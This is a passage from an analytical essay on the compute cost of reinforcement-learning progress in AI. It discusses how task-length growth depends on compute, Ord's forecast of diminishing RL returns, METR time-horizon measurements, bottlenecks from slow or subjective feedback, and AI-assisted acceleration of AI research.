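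How much progress that rate represents depends on the unit. If a unit is a doubling of task length, then at 1.18 units a year the length grows by a factor of 2.3 each year. The laboratory would go from tasks that take a person a 40-hour week to tasks that take a working year in just under five years. If a unit is one added hour, the same k and g add only 71 minutes a year, and the laboratory would reach just 46 hours after five years. We therefore can't tell from exponential cost alone whether progress will be fast or slow.

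This table shows how much task length grows each year if a unit is a doubling:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 10 times | 5.2 times |

Because the formula uses logarithms, squaring g, for example from 10 to 100, would double the number of units added each year. So would lowering k from 7 to its square root, about 2.6. A method that cuts all costs tenfold but leaves k and g unchanged adds 1.18 units once and does not change the yearly rate. A curriculum or better pretraining may do more, because either can reduce k.

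### What developers can afford

Chip supply limits how fast computation can grow across the industry. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. With k = 7, 2.5-fold growth allows an increase of about half a unit a year.

Some companies have grown faster than the chip supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on computation is rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But a company can outgrow the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it, and a training run can outgrow its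 company's supply only by using a larger share of the company's chips or using them for longer.

Better methods add to g, but the best-known figures on falling costs measure the price of *using* a model. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

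None of these numbers can be used in place of g. Epoch AI explains that part of the fall in prices comes from *distillation*, which means training a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one. Distillation makes a result cheaper to repeat, but somebody has to train the large model first. Prices also fall because chips improve, so multiplying the 13-fold fall by the growth in chip capacity would count some hardware progress twice.

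Measuring g for RL directly would require comparing the effective compute available for the same kind of training in successive years. The nearest long record comes from Atari, where the number of interactions needed to match an old result halved every 9 to 18 months, depending on the target. That is a 1.6- to 2.5-fold improvement a year, though the saving in computation was smaller. A g of 10 is therefore an illustration. Reaching it would require better methods to supply a factor of two to four a year, if the computation available for training grows between 2.5-fold and fivefold a year.

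### Why the first increases in RL were cheap

The early growth of RL in language models did not depend on large budgets, because RL began as a tiny part of the cost of training. Ord gives a rough example in which o1's training cost 1.01 times as much as its pretraining alone. With ten times as much RL, o3's would have cost 1.1 times as much. Multiplying RL by ten thus raised the total by only 9%. Each further tenfold increase raises it by more:

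| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | From 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| From 0.1 to 1 | From 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| From 1 to 10 | From 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| From 10 to 100 | From 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level. Companies disclose little about how they divide their training compute, so outsiders mostly have to guess at RL's share.

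When RL starts as a small share of training compute, early progress is faster than the same growth in total compute can sustain. Suppose a laboratory's total training compute grows fivefold a year and all the growth goes to RL. RL compute can grow about 400-fold in the first year if it starts at 1% of pretraining, but only ninefold if it starts equal to pretraining, and fivefold once it makes up nearly the whole total. With k = 7, and if progress depends on RL alone, these rates give 3.1, 1.1 and 0.8 units of progress a year. Extrapolating from the first year would therefore overestimate the eventual yearly progress by a factor of nearly four.

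This effect weakens the optimists' second premise, that the causes of past progress will continue. Ord estimates that by October 2025, developers had increased RL training about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total cost by about a million. Grok 4 was trained on 200,000 GPUs. Ord calculates that for such an increase, its developer would have to replace each GPU with five data centres of that size and use five years of the world's electricity production.

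That calculation assumes no improvement in methods or chips. If effective compute for RL grew tenfold a year, a millionfold increase would take six years. At 2.5-fold a year, it would take 15. At either rate, growth would be far slower than during the first millionfold increase, but it would not stop permanently.

### How forecasts treat longer tasks

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which used the human brain to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need, included a quantity called the *effective horizon length*. It measures how long a model has to work, on average, before the developer can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. (Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon is a different quantity.) Cotra assumed that training computation is proportional to this length, so each doubling of the length doubles the computation (k = 2). Even at that rate, going from one minute to one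 year takes 19 doublings, which multiplies the computation by about 500,000.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks by paying professionals to do them and recording how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve of the chance of success against the time people needed, and reports the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR calls this the agent's "time horizon", though it describes the difficulty of the task and has little to do with how long the agent works or how many decisions it makes.

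An agent with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may always succeed on some and always fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a measured time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the tasks with mixed results give RL both successes and failures to learn from.

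METR (2026) estimated in January 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can finish had doubled every 197 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In November, in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

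Forecasters have tended to expect less. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a task length of 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test the model. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result is near the top of Cotra's range, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

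Another forecast, *METR Time Horizons* (early 2026), took the low-base effect into account. It attributed much of the recent speed-up to the rapid growth of RL. It predicted that progress would begin to slow in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months in 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no such slowdown yet, but most of the predicted change was still to come.

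These doubling times determine only the ratio of ln g to ln k. A doubling every 3.6 months is 3.3 doublings a year. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, each doubling of task length multiplied the effective compute required by 1.3. The multiplier was 2 if effective compute grew tenfold a year and 2.8 if it grew 30-fold. The METR results are consistent with all three growth rates, because nobody has measured effective compute separately.

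The same rate may not hold at every task length, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the AI systems as tasks that took 30, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people took. A model that had just progressed through that range would appear to be improving unusually fast, even if its training budget had grown no faster than before.

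The trend holds under some other changes to the analysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people took, including on tasks that some or all of them failed. This changed doubling times by less than 10%. The task lengths were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about 1.2 doublings and would shift a forecast by four or five months at the recent pace.

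### Ord's forecast a year later

In October 2025 Ord predicted that one more tenfold increase in RL compute might improve reasoning beyond GPT-5, but would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Ord argued that OpenAI's charts showed low returns to RL and that RL compute was no longer growing from a low base. Ord also believed that gains from larger pretraining runs had already stalled, and so suggested that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

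Some evidence at the time supported this view. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that large increases in RL had not produced very large jumps in ability. Greenblatt estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical 210 days but much slower than dramatic gains from RL might have produced.

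The following year brought much larger gains than Ord's conclusion would suggest. When Tier 4, the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The same month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October.

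AI also got better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent ran every experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

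These results count against the idea that progress would slow sharply once cheap RL ran out. But developers changed several other things at the same time, so the results don't show that RL became cheaper, or even that cheap RL had run out.

One was how much computation they used to solve a problem. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, that is about a century of work by one agent. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that longer reasoning, which models learned through RL, probably caused much of the recent speed-up in AI progress. Tillman adds that some newer systems keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they did in training. This fits Ord's prediction that inference would become more important. If RL taught the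 models to use that extra computation, RL is also more valuable than its share of the training budget suggests.

But longer thinking can't explain all of the progress. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and the time horizon at this success rate had doubled about once a year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then found a horizon of around 30 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which the same researchers had not expected until the end of the decade. The model itself had improved, though the test can't show whether pretraining, RL or another change was responsible.

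Pretraining was still improving, at least at OpenAI. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures in November 2026 in which an unreleased model improved further on a key measure of pretraining.

Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and RL, in which the model learns from large amounts of computer-generated reasoning. In a discussion described in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that this stage takes a model about 80% of the way to its final performance after RL. If so, comparing a plain base model with a finished one overstates RL's contribution, because much of the improvement came from imitation. However, generating the reasoning may require an earlier model trained with RL, so the two contributions are hard to separate.

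Testing Ord's narrower claim would require knowing how much RL compute the 2026 models used and how they would have performed with a tenth of it. Ord may still be right that another tenfold increase in RL compute now costs nearly ten times as much. The broader suggestion that more computation would no longer make models more intelligent looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

### Where more computing power helps less

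Mathematics and programming suit RL unusually well because a computer can check the results quickly. In many other tasks, feedback is slow, expensive or subjective, and buying more chips does little to change that.

Slow feedback is the easiest case to calculate. In Pu and colleagues' experiment with simulated apps, the model went through 90 rounds of attempts, each of which depended on the results of the one before. If each result took a month to arrive, as it might for a marketing campaign, 90 rounds would take seven and a half years. A company could make thousands of attempts in parallel within each round, but the rounds would still have to happen in sequence. Here g is the growth in the number of rounds that fit into a year, and adding chips doesn't increase that number. A good simulator would remove the delay, as simulators did for walking robots, but nobody has an accurate simulator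 of customers or of a research field.

METR's latest tests included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the organization gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, none met its standard for an employee.

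Data from inside AI companies also show much shorter task lengths than the benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so internal work would lag behind the benchmarks by only a year and a half if it improved as fast as they did. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the estimates predict. That would mean that messy work has a higher k, or benefits less from whatever raises g, so a forecast based on tidy tasks would predict progress that is too fast as well as too early. As Naam discusses, the comparison may overstate the gap if some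 of the internal tasks were impossible for anyone.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of research work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference software. Programming has plenty of automatic tests, so a lack of checkable feedback can't be the only reason agents fail.

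RL also needs *environments*, each consisting of a task, a setting in which the model can act, and a way to score the result. Epoch AI suspects that better and more varied environments account for much of the recent improvement in RL. If that is right, g depends partly on how fast developers can build them. In Cheng, Xie and colleagues' experiments, extra computation stopped helping far sooner with 500 problems than with 6,000.

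Some skills may need few environments, since Pu and colleagues used only 90 tasks. Models can also write and test many programming tasks themselves. Creating tasks is harder when someone has to decide what counts as a good result. In the discussion that 张 describes, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said that companies need large teams for the later stages of training because people have to judge how models should behave in countless situations. METR's failed experiment with AI-designed evaluations is also relevant, because useful evaluations and training environments both need a meaningful task and a sound way to score it.

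### AI research as a source of faster growth

So far g has been a constant, but it could rise if AI systems help to develop better training methods. The number of units added each year would then rise too, even if k stayed the same.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The twofold estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across analyses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most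 of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

Assuming that the measured improvement corresponds to units of complexity, if g was 10 before, it would have to be 100 now to double the pace. Even a 1.4-fold increase in pace would require a g of about 25. Suppose the original tenfold growth came from 3 times as much computation and methods that were 3.3 times as efficient each year. If computation kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to become 33 times as efficient each year to double the pace.

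Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that making methods improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour, in a simple model where labour and computation for experiments matter equally. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the figure at perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, writes that the trend, naively extrapolated, would lead to superintelligence within a year.

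Computation could hold back progress in this model, because ten times as much labour is worth much less if researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Choosing better experiments, a skill that *TasteVal* measures, would ease that limit by getting more information from the same computation. Spending on AI agents is also rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI nevertheless expects overall progress to lag behind such measures of activity, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

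Progress in methods may also depend on growth in computation, because some methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. If computation stopped growing, research on methods would then yield less than past records imply. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but considers the effect small. Davidson reasons that companies probably measure their progress every few months, at roughly the scale they are then using, so their measurements include little of the growth in computation. The data needed to test this are mostly private.

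Another limit is that models are still weak at some of the work involved in AI research. In the discussion described by 张, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten distinguished research with a clear target, which a system can optimise, from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target in advance. O'Neill's example of open-ended science is the decision to train models to predict text when DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. If raising g mostly takes improvements to existing methods, RL can train models to make them, with measured results as the reward. If it takes changes of direction like the move to text prediction, the feedback may come years later, and models would have very few examples to learn from.
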